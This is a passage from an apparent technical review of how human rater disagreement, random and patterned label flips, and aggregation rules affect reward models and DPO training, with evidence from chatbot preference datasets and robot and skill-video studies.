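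This doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, because a person can have a good reason for a choice and still forget which text it was about. Participants had to recognize unfamiliar text from memory, without seeing the two responses side by side. Some also noticed more than they reported. Wu found signs of awareness in 40% of participants, and nine who had reported no swaps during the task described them in a questionnaire afterwards.

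A more direct test is to ask people to choose again, as in the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* described earlier. Raters made the same choice only 68.0% of the time, and less often if their original preference was slight. The researchers had used a language model to select pairs with substantial differences, but two very different answers can still be about equally useful to the person who asked. The scale also allowed ties, so some of the 24 changes may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals. The researchers nevertheless considered the slight preferences too inconsistent to use for testing their model.

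Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some ratings reflect no preference. Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which a person scored an identical exchange more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

The team classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no real view and gave a number because the task required one, and another 14 as preferences formed on the spot. For example, one rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 points on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. The team attributed four cases to confusion or inattention and one to a real but unsettled view. These proportions describe only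 cases that the team selected for inconsistency, and the classification depends on whether the researchers could imagine a reason for a preference.

Wording can also change a rating. Ghafouri and colleagues examined PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful it would be to answer a request. The same person's scores for two requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a rewording of it. But all 281 comparisons came from only three pairs of requests, so the rate could be quite different for other wordings.

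The finding mentioned earlier, that removing the less consistent raters flipped the majority harm label on 18.6% of prompts, has the largest practical consequences. The team measured consistency by grouping prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and dividing the variance of each person's ratings within a theme by the variance in random groups of that person's ratings. The measure did not use repeat ratings of the same prompt. As a result, someone who carefully distinguishes mild privacy problems from severe ones can count as inconsistent, while someone who gives every privacy prompt the same rating counts as consistent.

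The raters who were more consistent by this measure also rated prompts as more harmful, by an average of 13 points out of 100. Removing the less consistent raters therefore moves the majority toward stricter judgements. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the majority label on 17 prompts compared with using everyone, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Any other split that separated strict raters from lenient ones could have a similar effect.

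The less consistent raters may also have real but weak views. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who would choose A over B in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. Such a person would repeat their choice only 62.5% of the time. Even the 58.6% repeat rate for slight preferences in the memory study is what we would expect if each rater had a 71% chance of choosing her favorite, or if 17% of those preferences were completely firm and the rest were coin tosses. Two judgements per person are not enough to tell these possibilities apart.

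The greeting and the reactor requests are good evidence that some ratings carry little information about what people value. The 18.6% figure is weaker evidence, because it may come from removing people who were more lenient as much as from removing noise. The team leaves open whether filtering out less consistent raters would produce a better reward model. Until someone tests this, developers have little reason to treat the stricter majority as correct.

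### Lasting differences of taste or value

Zhang and colleagues examined disagreement in two datasets built mainly from real user requests. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They called a pair diverging if raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, compared with 24% in HelpSteer2. Quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.268 in MultiPref and 0.389 in HelpSteer2. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one rater who strongly preferred it.

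The team read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Apparent cause | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Which reading of the request to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
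| Format | Whether and how to use lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether a request is too harmful to answer | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
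| Two refusals | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Whether a response is wrong, and how much that matters | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Refusals caused much more of the disagreement in MultiPref, probably because more of its prompts were likely to be refused. The "errors" are mistakes in the responses, not by the raters. Raters can disagree over an invented fact because one of them overlooked it, which is a slip, or because both saw it and only one thought it important, which is a difference in values.

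Three authors then independently labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their kappa for agreement on the full set of causes was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2. Krippendorff's alpha, which also counts partial overlap between sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This is moderate agreement, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than rater mistakes. Their data support the weaker claim that most diverging pairs differ in ways people could reasonably care about. They inferred the causes from the responses, and the most visible difference in a pair, such as length, may not be why the raters split. Some pairs that differ in length are also close in quality, and raters may split for that reason instead. Showing a lasting preference for brevity would require evidence that the same people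 chose the shorter response across many pairs.

A test in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) could provide that evidence without asking anyone to judge a pair twice. The researchers keep the responses to each item fixed but shuffle which rater gave which, 5,000 times. Shuffling preserves the disagreement on each item but breaks the link between one person's responses to different items. If the real raters differ from each other more than the shuffled ones do, they have lasting habits.

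The researchers applied the test to the explanations that people wrote for their labels in two datasets. Raters differed more than chance would predict on 15 of 20 features of their explanations in the set of sentence pairs that Weber-Genzel and colleagues collected, and on 18 of 20 in the other dataset, although most of the differences were small. One could run the same test on preference data to see whether raters differ in how often they choose the longer response.

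Groups of raters can also have lasting differences. The statistical model in *NUTMEG* (2025) estimates how reliable each rater is while looking for groups that consistently give different labels. People with shared values tend to differ from other raters in similar ways, while a careless rater's differences follow no particular pattern. In tests on artificial and real data, the model recovered each group's labels and reduced the influence of careless raters.

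### Combining agreement with repeat judgements

A simple calculation shows how much of the disagreement is lasting. For one pair of outputs, let *p* be the probability that a given rater chooses the left one. If everyone has the same *p*, a rater disagrees with herself as often as with anyone else. If people differ in *p*, they agree with themselves more often. Let *S* be the rate at which raters repeat their own choices and *A* the rate at which different raters agree. Then

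S − A = 2 × the variance of *p* between raters, averaged over pairs

provided that raters don't remember their earlier choices. Close pairs, slips and unstable preferences lower both rates, and lasting differences lower only *A*.

The study by Abercrombie and colleagues described earlier reports how often raters disagreed with themselves and with each other on four tasks. The last column of the table divides the first rate by the second to estimate what share of the disagreement would remain if lasting differences between raters disappeared.

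| Task | Agreement with others | Agreement with self | Share of disagreement that is not lasting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% | 81% |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% | 85% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 58.6% | 72.6% | 66% |
| Whether an expression refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% | 82% |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 77% |

About three-quarters of the disagreement did not last. This is surprising for offensive language, where people might be expected to hold firm differences in values. The share that lasted was largest for judging whether one sentence implies another, a task researchers often treat as objective. But the study was small and used texts that earlier raters had disagreed on. These proportions may not hold for comparisons between chatbot responses.

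Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using raters' agreement with themselves and with each other to identify why they disagree. High self-agreement with low agreement between raters would suggest differing perspectives, and low rates of both would suggest ambiguity, difficulty or careless work. To check this, two researchers labeled each text as straightforward, ambiguous or subjective. The researchers' own agreement was low, with kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 depending on the task, and their final labels had no clear relationship to the two rates. Either the method does not separate the causes of disagreement or the researchers could not recognize them by reading the texts.

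The agreement rate alone doesn't show why raters disagree. Suppose two raters agree 68% of the time because choices on every pair of outputs split 80 to 20. Each rater might lean toward the same output but waver, choosing it 80% of the time. Everyone might firmly prefer that output but click the wrong button one time in five. Or 80% of raters might always choose it while 20% always choose the other. Asking raters to judge the same pairs again would identify the third case, because everyone would agree with themselves every time. It would not separate the first two, where raters would agree with themselves 68% of the time, but letting them review their choices might.

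A very high agreement rate, such as 95%, is more informative because it leaves little room for wavering, independent mistakes or differences in taste, though the raters could still all be making the same mistake.

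## How random and patterned disagreement change what the model learns

For a given split between raters on a single pair, training pulls the reward margin toward the same value whether the disagreement is random or patterned. The cause matters because it determines how raters split on the rest of the data. Random disagreement shrinks the margins but keeps the outputs in the same order, so the model can still learn that order from more comparisons. Patterned disagreement, which follows features of the outputs or the raters, can change the order, and collecting more comparisons does not restore it.

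### Random flips

Suppose that raters would choose A with probability *P*, and that a random error then reverses each choice with probability *e*. The share of recorded choices for A becomes

P′ = (1 − e)P + e(1 − P) = e + (1 − 2e)P

As long as *e* is below one half, P′ is above one half exactly when *P* is, so the favorite in each pair stays the same. If *P* = 0.9 and *e* = 0.2, the recorded share is 0.74, and the best reward margin falls from 2.20 to 1.05. With the same *e*, a unanimous pair has a best margin of 1.39, whereas it would otherwise have none.

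Flips also increase the number of comparisons a developer needs. They multiply the favorite's lead by 1 − 2*e*, here 0.6, without reducing the random variation in the result. Because that variation shrinks only with the square root of the number of votes, finding the favorite in a close pair takes about 1/(1 − 2*e*)² times as many votes, or 2.8 times. The multiplier is larger for lopsided pairs, but they need far fewer votes to begin with.

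Two raters would agree on this pair 82% of the time without flips and 61.5% of the time with them. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa drops from 0.64 to 0.23, which is (1 − 2*e*)² times its original value. So when the flips are random, halving kappa roughly doubles the data needed, but the model can still learn the right order.

### How much random flipping reward models tolerate

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models on four public datasets, starting from four language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the comparisons. With 30% swapped, 13 of the 16 reward models kept at least 90% of their best accuracy, and the worst kept 79%.

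Shen and colleagues conclude that performance is unaffected until 30–40% of labels are wrong. This understates the harm, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of that leaves it at 63%, which loses about a third of its advantage over guessing.

As the formula predicts, the flips made the models less confident, moving the probabilities they gave to the preferred responses toward 50%. On one dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.183 to 0.086, which suggests that the original model was overconfident. But Shen and colleagues point out that a model can reach a gap of zero by giving each response in every pair a probability of 50%.

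Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons gave the lowest figure for three of the four language models, perhaps because more of its labels were already wrong. If 20% of the labels are wrong, flipping a random 30% of all labels makes 38% wrong. But this can't be the whole explanation, because models trained on votes from a public chatbot-comparison site lost confidence just as quickly and still kept 92–95% of their accuracy.

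The system trained on the comparisons can get worse by more than these accuracy figures suggest. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026) trained versions of a small chatbot with direct preference optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, using changes in its output probabilities as reward scores. They compared chatbots trained on partly flipped labels with one trained on the original labels. The chatbot trained with 10% of labels flipped at random won 45.9% of the time, and the one trained with 30% flipped won 34.5%. A reward model picked the winners, so human judges might give different results. Wu's label-flipping experiment, described later, also concerns the gap between a reward model's accuracy and its usefulness.

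### The same votes from two populations

Disagreement that depends on the rater can be impossible to detect from the votes. Suppose that in one population, every rater chooses A with probability 0.598. In another, 60% of raters choose A 99% of the time, and the other 40% choose it 1% of the time. Both populations give A the same expected share of votes.

| | Wavering population | Divided population |
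|---|---|---|
| Share of choices for A | 59.8% | 59.8% |
| Two raters agree | 51.9% | 51.9% |
| Best reward margin | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| A rater repeats her own choice | 51.9% | 98.0% |
| Average of the raters' own margins | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Training produces the same reward model in both cases. No model could be more accurate for the wavering population, but for the divided one, giving the model each rater's group could raise its accuracy from 59.8% to 99%. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) simulates two annotators with strong and opposite preferences. A system trained as if there were only one annotator matched neither.

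The last row of the table matters if developers want the output that people like most on average. Suppose 60% of raters choose A 90% of the time, and the rest choose it 1% of the time. A gets 54.4% of the choices, so it receives the higher score. But the majority prefers A by a margin of 2.2 and the minority prefers B by 4.6, so B is ahead by 0.52 on average. This calculation assumes that a rater's consistency measures how much she cares.

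Aiyer and Shao (2026) explain in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that no amount of data can reveal such a reversal if each person makes only one comparison. Having the same person judge the same pair several times can reveal it. They prove that the number of repeats needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/gap, where the gap is the difference in average preference. Each halving of the gap therefore adds a fixed number of repeats. The proof assumes that a person's repeated choices are independent, which is doubtful if she remembers her earlier ones. Existing data also contain few repeats. One release from the chatbot-comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each.

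Comparisons of different pairs can help too, if developers record who made them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that two comparisons per rater can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population, under mild assumptions about the form of those preferences. Another review, *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), states that recovering the mix requires rankings of three or more responses. The two claims are compatible if the second applies only to comparisons that aren't linked by rater, because a ranking also ties several choices to one person.

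### Ranking by Borda count

When raters compare more than two outputs, lasting differences in their preferences can change which output gets the highest score. Suppose 60% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The table shows how often raters prefer each output to the others.

| Output | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
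| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most raters prefer A to B and A to C. Yet a reward model trained on equal numbers of each of the three comparisons scores B highest, at about 1.55, compared with 1.25 for A and 0 for C. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when information that affects raters' choices is missing from the model's input, the learned scores rank outputs by the last column, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give any output any score.

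At the lowest possible loss, each output's average predicted win rate equals its average actual win rate. Raising an output's score always raises its predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the outputs in the same order as their actual win rates. Random flips don't change this order because they turn each average *b* into *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*b*.

In the example, the trained model is right on 40% of comparisons between A and B, 60% between A and C, and 100% between B and C, for a preference accuracy of 66.7%. Scores that put A first would reach 73.3%, so the model falls short of the accuracy ceiling even with unlimited data. It also falls slightly below the raters' agreement rate of 68%.

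The result also depends on what the developers do with the votes. If they give the model only the majority label for each pair, A wins both of its contests and gets the highest score. Halpern and colleagues identify this method with another voting rule, the Copeland rule. Removing C from the data puts A first too. A would also come first if the 60% who favor A falsely claimed to prefer C to B, because the averages would then be 60% for A, 50% for C and 40% for B.

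Borda counts don't measure how much an output matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers mostly have high incomes. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out, although the students who need it lose far more than the others gain. If the hidden differences affect each output independently and in the same way, the Borda order matches the order of average benefit. But in general, no method can guarantee that match from comparisons alone.

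They also tested real reward models on Anthropic's dataset, where some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The model trained only on helpfulness labels matched held-out helpfulness judgements 72.6% of the time, compared with 68.2% for the model trained on both kinds. The combined model also scored a harmful answer above a safe one on 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit harm, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels. Each set of labels followed a pattern, but the combined model had no input showing which instructions the raters had followed. Models that learn separate groups, described later, are designed to infer this kind of information.

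A real reward model can order a pair incorrectly even when every rater agrees on it, because the same parameters produce all the scores and the model cannot adjust each one independently. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, for models whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, the best overall fit can reverse a unanimous pair when other comparisons have a stronger effect on the same weights.

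### When a model learns the raters' errors

Patterned errors can make a model look better than it is. Reidsma and Carletta showed this in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), using simulated data for which they knew the correct labels. They generated 3,000 items, each with one of five labels and a feature that partly predicted it. They then corrupted the labels to imitate a human rater, at 200 levels of disagreement from a kappa of 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted items and measured its accuracy on the other 1,000 against both the corrupted labels and the correct ones.

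When the errors were random, the network was more accurate than its test score suggested. It had not learned the errors, because they were unpredictable, so some of its correct answers didn't match the corrupted test labels and counted as wrong. The flip formula gives the size of this effect for a choice between two outputs. If 20% of test labels are randomly wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time will appear to be right 74% of the time.

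In the other condition, the simulated rater overused the rarest label. At low kappa, the network appeared more accurate than it was, because it had learned to overuse that label and was tested on labels with the same bias. When the feature strongly predicted the correct label, this happened only below a kappa of about 0.55, but when the feature was a weak predictor, it could happen even above 0.8, the usual threshold for reliable data.

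The equivalent habit in preference data would be preferring a visible feature such as length. Suppose all raters choose the longer response every time, although it is better in only 70% of pairs. The raters would agree 100% of the time, and a reward model that learned to score longer responses higher would have a measured accuracy of 100% but a true accuracy of 70%. By contrast, a habit of clicking the left-hand response does little harm if the order is random. The reward model's input doesn't include which side a response was on, so these errors act like random flips.

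Reidsma and Carletta propose testing for patterns in disagreement by taking only the items on which two raters disagree and checking whether one rater's labels are related to the other's. If one rater regularly labels rhetorical questions as yes/no questions and the other does not, a relationship should appear. They warn that there may still be a pattern even if the test finds no relationship.

The test does not work on comparisons because, with only two options, raters who disagree have always made opposite choices. Each rater's label can therefore be predicted perfectly from the other's, whatever caused the disagreement. A workable substitute is to count how often each rater chose the longer response in the disputed pairs. If the disagreements are random and the raters make errors equally often, each should choose it about half the time. But this count would miss a bias that both raters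 share, because a shared bias creates no disputes.

### Losses that correct for flips

If developers know the flip rate, they can build it into the loss. Let *p* be the probability that the reward model gives to the recorded choice. The corrected loss is

L = −log[(1 − e)p + e(1 − p)]

Two common alternatives are label smoothing, which treats each label as only partly true, and a loss that adjusts for the average effect of flipped labels. Their DPO versions are cDPO and rDPO, respectively. The table uses formulas from *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) to show how strongly one comparison pushes the scores toward the recorded choice when *e* is 0.2.

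| Loss | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Corrected loss above | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Label smoothing (cDPO) | 0.70 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Average adjustment (rDPO) | 1.23 | 0.83 | 0.43 |

The corrected loss gives little weight to a label that the model confidently contradicts, since that label is probably flipped. Label smoothing pushes the scores back together once *p* exceeds 0.8. The rDPO loss pushes harder on every comparison to make up for the flipped ones, which push the wrong way.

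The agreement rate alone is not enough to determine *e*, because real differences between raters and random errors can produce the same rate. Where the differences are real, correcting for random flips would make the model overconfident.

Knowing the true flip rate did not solve the problem in Luo and colleagues' chatbot experiment either. Averaged over flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, ordinary DPO won 40.7% of the time against the chatbot trained on the original labels. Given the correct rate, rDPO won 45.3% of the time and cDPO won 36.8%.

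Two methods that adjust each comparison separately, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, both had win rates of about 54%. They also won 53–54% when no flips were added, so undoing flips cannot be the only source of their advantage. PLC-DPO spread its corrections evenly over flipped and unflipped labels, and at most half of the labels RW-DPO marked as suspect were real flips. Both methods may help mainly by making the chatbot fit all its training labels less closely.

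### Flips that depend on the pair

Real errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009), argue that raters agree on easy items and label hard ones at random, as in the split dataset described earlier. Hard items tend to resemble each other, so the random labels cluster together and can distort what a model learns about easy items nearby. This distortion shrinks as the dataset grows for methods that minimize training errors, but may never shrink for at least one learning algorithm that was popular at the time.

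Xu and colleagues tested errors that a model could learn. They flipped labels according to features of each pair, mainly response length, then trained a one-billion-parameter language model and measured its accuracy on unaltered labels. The table shows results for a dataset on which DPO is almost perfectly accurate when no labels are flipped. Their own method, FA-DPO, uses the corrected loss but estimates a separate flip rate for each pair.

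| Labels flipped | DPO | A model that copied every flip | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 100% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 90% | 99.2% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 80% | 98.1% |
| 30% | 73.3% | 70% | 99.0% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 60% | 98.8% |

The middle column shows the accuracy a model would have if it learned the flips perfectly and applied them to the test pairs. DPO's accuracy is within four points of this at every flip rate, so the language model probably learned most of the flips as if they were real preferences. If the flips had been random, its accuracy should have stayed high even at a 40% flip rate, given enough data.

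FA-DPO succeeded at 40% because Xu and colleagues gave it the lengths of the responses, which largely determined which labels were flipped. Developers rarely know which features mislead their raters. On the original labels of a second, harder dataset, FA-DPO's accuracy was 73.1%, compared with 70.8% for the best alternative, and a chatbot trained with it did no better than one trained with ordinary DPO.

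Having only one label per pair also limits what any method can infer. Luo and colleagues consider a method that is given the true vote shares and classifies each label as flipped or correct, when the two are equally common. Its error rate equals the smaller vote share, so it would be wrong 10% of the time on a 90–10 pair and 40% on a 60–40 pair.

Their simulations compare random label flips with patterned ones. The score of each output was a weighted sum of its features, and they measured the angle between the learned weights and the true ones. A larger angle means the model ranks more outputs in the wrong order. With correct labels, the angle was 0.15. Ordinary training gave 0.38 when the flips were random and 0.59 when they followed a feature unrelated to the true preference. Adjusting the loss for a constant flip rate brought the scores closer to their proper size but left both angles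 almost unchanged. The best method reduced the angle for patterned flips only to 0.57.

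## Physical skills and code quality, where ratings can be checked

Raters' choices alone will not reveal a mistake the raters share. For physical skills and code, researchers can check those choices against a simulator's reward, a robot's success at its task, or a program's test results. These measures are also imperfect. In one of the robot studies below, for example, the raters were probably right and the simulator's reward wrong.

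### Standing, walking and running in simulation

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, using about 900 human comparisons of short video clips. A reward function for a backflip is hard to write by hand, but people can easily see which of two clips looks more like a backflip.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, chose tasks with a reward function so they could check the raters against it. A simulated two-legged figure learned to stand, walk or run. In each of ten rounds, 50 people judged each of 200 pairs of clips. Raters could choose either clip, call a tie or say they couldn't tell. The researchers trained a reward model on the majority labels and used its scores to train a policy, the program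 that controls the figure's movements. Other policies learned from synthetic labels, which always favor the clip that earns more of the simulator's own reward. In all, 2,033 people from 46 countries gave about 280,000 judgements.

Agreement rose during training, from a Fleiss' kappa of about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. Over the same period, the policies trained on human labels started level with the others but ended well behind them. The table shows the simulator reward each policy earned as a share of what a policy trained directly on that reward earned at the same point.

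| Training steps | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| 0 to 190,000 | Synthetic | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| 190,000 to 500,000 | Synthetic | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

The last round of comparisons was at step 190,000, and the policies then trained for another 310,000 steps against fixed reward models. The gap therefore reflects how well each reward model scored movements it had not been trained on. The gap was largest for standing, at 0.35, compared with 0.11 for walking and 0.07 for running. Raters agreed most about standing in the later rounds, but their majority labels for that task matched the synthetic labels least often over the whole of training. Three tasks is a very small sample, but among them the raters' agreement did not predict how well a policy would do by the simulator's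 measure.

At first the figure moves almost at random, so neither clip in a pair looks much like walking. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that agreement rose because later pairs more often contained one clip that was clearly closer to the target. They also argue that judging gets harder for people as the figure approaches the target, which seems to contradict the rising kappa. Both could be true if raters agree about large differences, such as whether the figure is upright, but overlook small ones that affect the simulator's reward. The study did not test this explanation.

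The low kappa at the start did little harm because each label combined 50 votes. If raters had only two options and every pair were equally clear, a kappa of 0.1 would mean that the favorite got 66% of the votes. A majority of 50 raters would then pick the favorite about 99% of the time. A majority of three would pick it only 73% of the time, so labels from three raters per pair would have been much worse at the same kappa.

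Human labels worked better than synthetic ones after the first round. This is the study's cleanest comparison, because the figure had not yet started to learn any of the three tasks and people judged the same 200 pairs for each.

| Task | Majority label matches synthetic label | Performance, human labels | Performance, synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 |
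| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

The match rates understate how often human and synthetic labels favored the same clip, because people called ties and the synthetic labeler never did. Metcalf and colleagues attribute the human labels' advantage to those ties. A tie trains the reward model to rate two clips about equally, whereas a synthetic label always marks one as better, even when both show aimless movement. Running had the lowest match rate and the smallest difference in performance, so two sets of labels can disagree often and still train similar policies.

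The team also used agreement to choose training data. They trained separate reward models on the 100 first-round pairs with the highest agreement, the 100 with the lowest, and 100 drawn at random, and measured the resulting policies in the same way.

| Pairs used for training | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with the highest agreement | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1.08 |
| 100 drawn at random | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
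| 100 with the lowest agreement | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.87 |

The lowest-agreement pairs gave the worst policies on every task, so agreement carried some information about the value of a label. But random pairs gave better policies than the highest-agreement pairs for standing and much better ones for walking, while the difference for running was within a standard deviation. Raters had rejected 27 of the 200 pairs as impossible to judge, and with only 173 left, the highest and lowest groups shared 27 pairs. Because of this overlap, the true contrast between the groups is probably larger than the table shows.

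Random pairs may have succeeded partly because they are more varied. Pairs that almost everyone judges alike contain only the most obvious differences, while a random sample also includes ties and finer distinctions. Gooding and Mansoor found something similar when they selected pairs of summaries by agreement.

Metcalf and colleagues did not report how accurately their reward models predicted held-out human choices. Their results therefore concern only the outside measure, on which a higher kappa did not mean a better policy.

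### Videos of people at work

Studies of human skill provide the missing comparison with raters. In *Who's Better?*, Doughty, Damen and Mayol-Cuevas (2017) had four crowdworkers watch each pair of videos and choose the person who showed more skill at rolling pizza dough, drawing or moving beans with chopsticks. For each task, they trained a neural network to give the more skilled performance a higher score, so the network was effectively a reward model. They measured its accuracy only on pairs where all four raters agreed.

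The table also includes RankSVM, an older ranking method tested for comparison. The last column gives an estimate of the network's accuracy on all pairs, assuming it would do no better than chance on pairs where raters disagreed.

| Task | All four raters agreed | Network's accuracy on those pairs | RankSVM's accuracy on those pairs | Network's estimated accuracy on all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
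| Dough rolling | 34% | 79.4% | 72.0% | 60% |
| Drawing | 65% | 83.2% | 71.5% | 72% |
| Chopsticks | 69% | 71.5% | 76.6% | 65% |

A domain with little agreement can look easy to learn if the developers drop every pair that raters disputed. Raters were unanimous half as often on dough rolling as on chopsticks, yet the network's published accuracy was eight points higher on dough rolling, which makes agreement look like a poor predictor. But the dough-rolling test contained only the clearest third of the pairs. When the disputed pairs are counted as guesses, dough rolling falls to last place in accuracy, as its low agreement would suggest.

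Accuracy also depends on the method. RankSVM had its highest accuracy on chopsticks, the task with the most agreement, but the network had its lowest accuracy there. Because the two methods differ this much, three tasks are too few to show whether agreement predicts accuracy. Accuracy did depend on the gap in skill, as all the methods approached 100% on the pairs furthest apart in the ranking and made most of their errors on neighbors. Some test pairs included a video that had also appeared in a training pair, so the results are weaker evidence of how the models would judge people they had never seen.

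Doughty and colleagues also used videos of surgeons practicing knots and stitches, on which their network was 70.2% accurate. They list at least 95% of the pairs of videos as consistent. One expert scored every video, so this figure means only that the expert seldom gave two videos the same score, and it doesn't measure agreement between raters. The time taken, the most obvious outside measure, isn't a reliable substitute for the expert's scores. It correlated with them at 0.72 for tying knots but only 0.34 for suturing and 0.23 for passing a needle.

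### Videos of robots

Recent robot studies use general-purpose vision-language models, which read text and video, as judges. In *R2S-Eval*, Wang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) had the same three people compare 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings. One was LIBERO, a public set of simulated tasks, and the other was a simulator adjusted to match a real two-armed robot handling cups, balls and blocks. In both settings, about a third of the pairs showed two successes, a third two failures and a third one of each.

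| | LIBERO | Simulator matched to a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| All three raters agreed | 78.5% | 80.0% |
| Two raters agree, worked out from the row above | 85.7% | 86.7% |
| Average judge matches the majority | 82.9% | 90.9% |
| Correlation between judges' ranking of policies and their success rates | 0.82 | 0.96 |

The third row averages the eight judges' rates. (The paper prints 91.9% for the second setting, but its eight figures average 90.9%.) The judges' accuracy was eight points higher in the second setting, which is probably more than chance with 200 pairs in each. Their rankings of the six policies were also closer to the policies' success rates there. Human agreement differed by one point between the settings, so it did not predict either improvement. Wang and colleagues point out that the policies differed more from each other in the second setting, which would make them easier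 to rank.

People judge more than success when they evaluate a robot's performance. In *RoboArena* (2025), evaluators at many sites ran pairs of policies on real robots, scored how far each succeeded and said which they preferred. In 11% of trials, the preference did not follow from the scores. One evaluator scored both policies as completing the whole task but preferred the one that did it on the first try.

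*Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) tested three robot reward models on trials from the same project. The models ranked 72–77% of pairs in the same order as the evaluators when the robot picked up and put down an object, but only 52–62% when it used a tool. Each trial had only one evaluator, so there is no agreement rate to compare with this decline. Evaluators might also have disagreed with each other more about tool use.

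The errors suggest that the models were mostly at fault. In a separate test, a robot had to lift a lid and put it down without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models gave the performance high rewards. Raters are unlikely to disagree about a collision that the instructions forbid. One model's rankings also moved closer to the evaluators' after it was shown videos of real failures, which would not have happened if inconsistent evaluators had been the only limit. Tian and colleagues blame the training data, which consist mainly of successful performances.

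#### When raters and simulators disagree

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares human ratings with simulators' scores in four groups of tasks. Two of the researchers rated how completely the robot had done its task in 257 clips. On the 24 clips they both rated, their ratings had a correlation of 0.83.

| Tasks | Correlation between human rating and simulator's score | Average human rating | Average simulator's score |
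|---|---|---|---|
| Arm pushes buttons, opens drawers | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Simple bodies move or balance | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Robot feeds, washes or scratches a person | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| Humanoid walks or crawls | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.33 |

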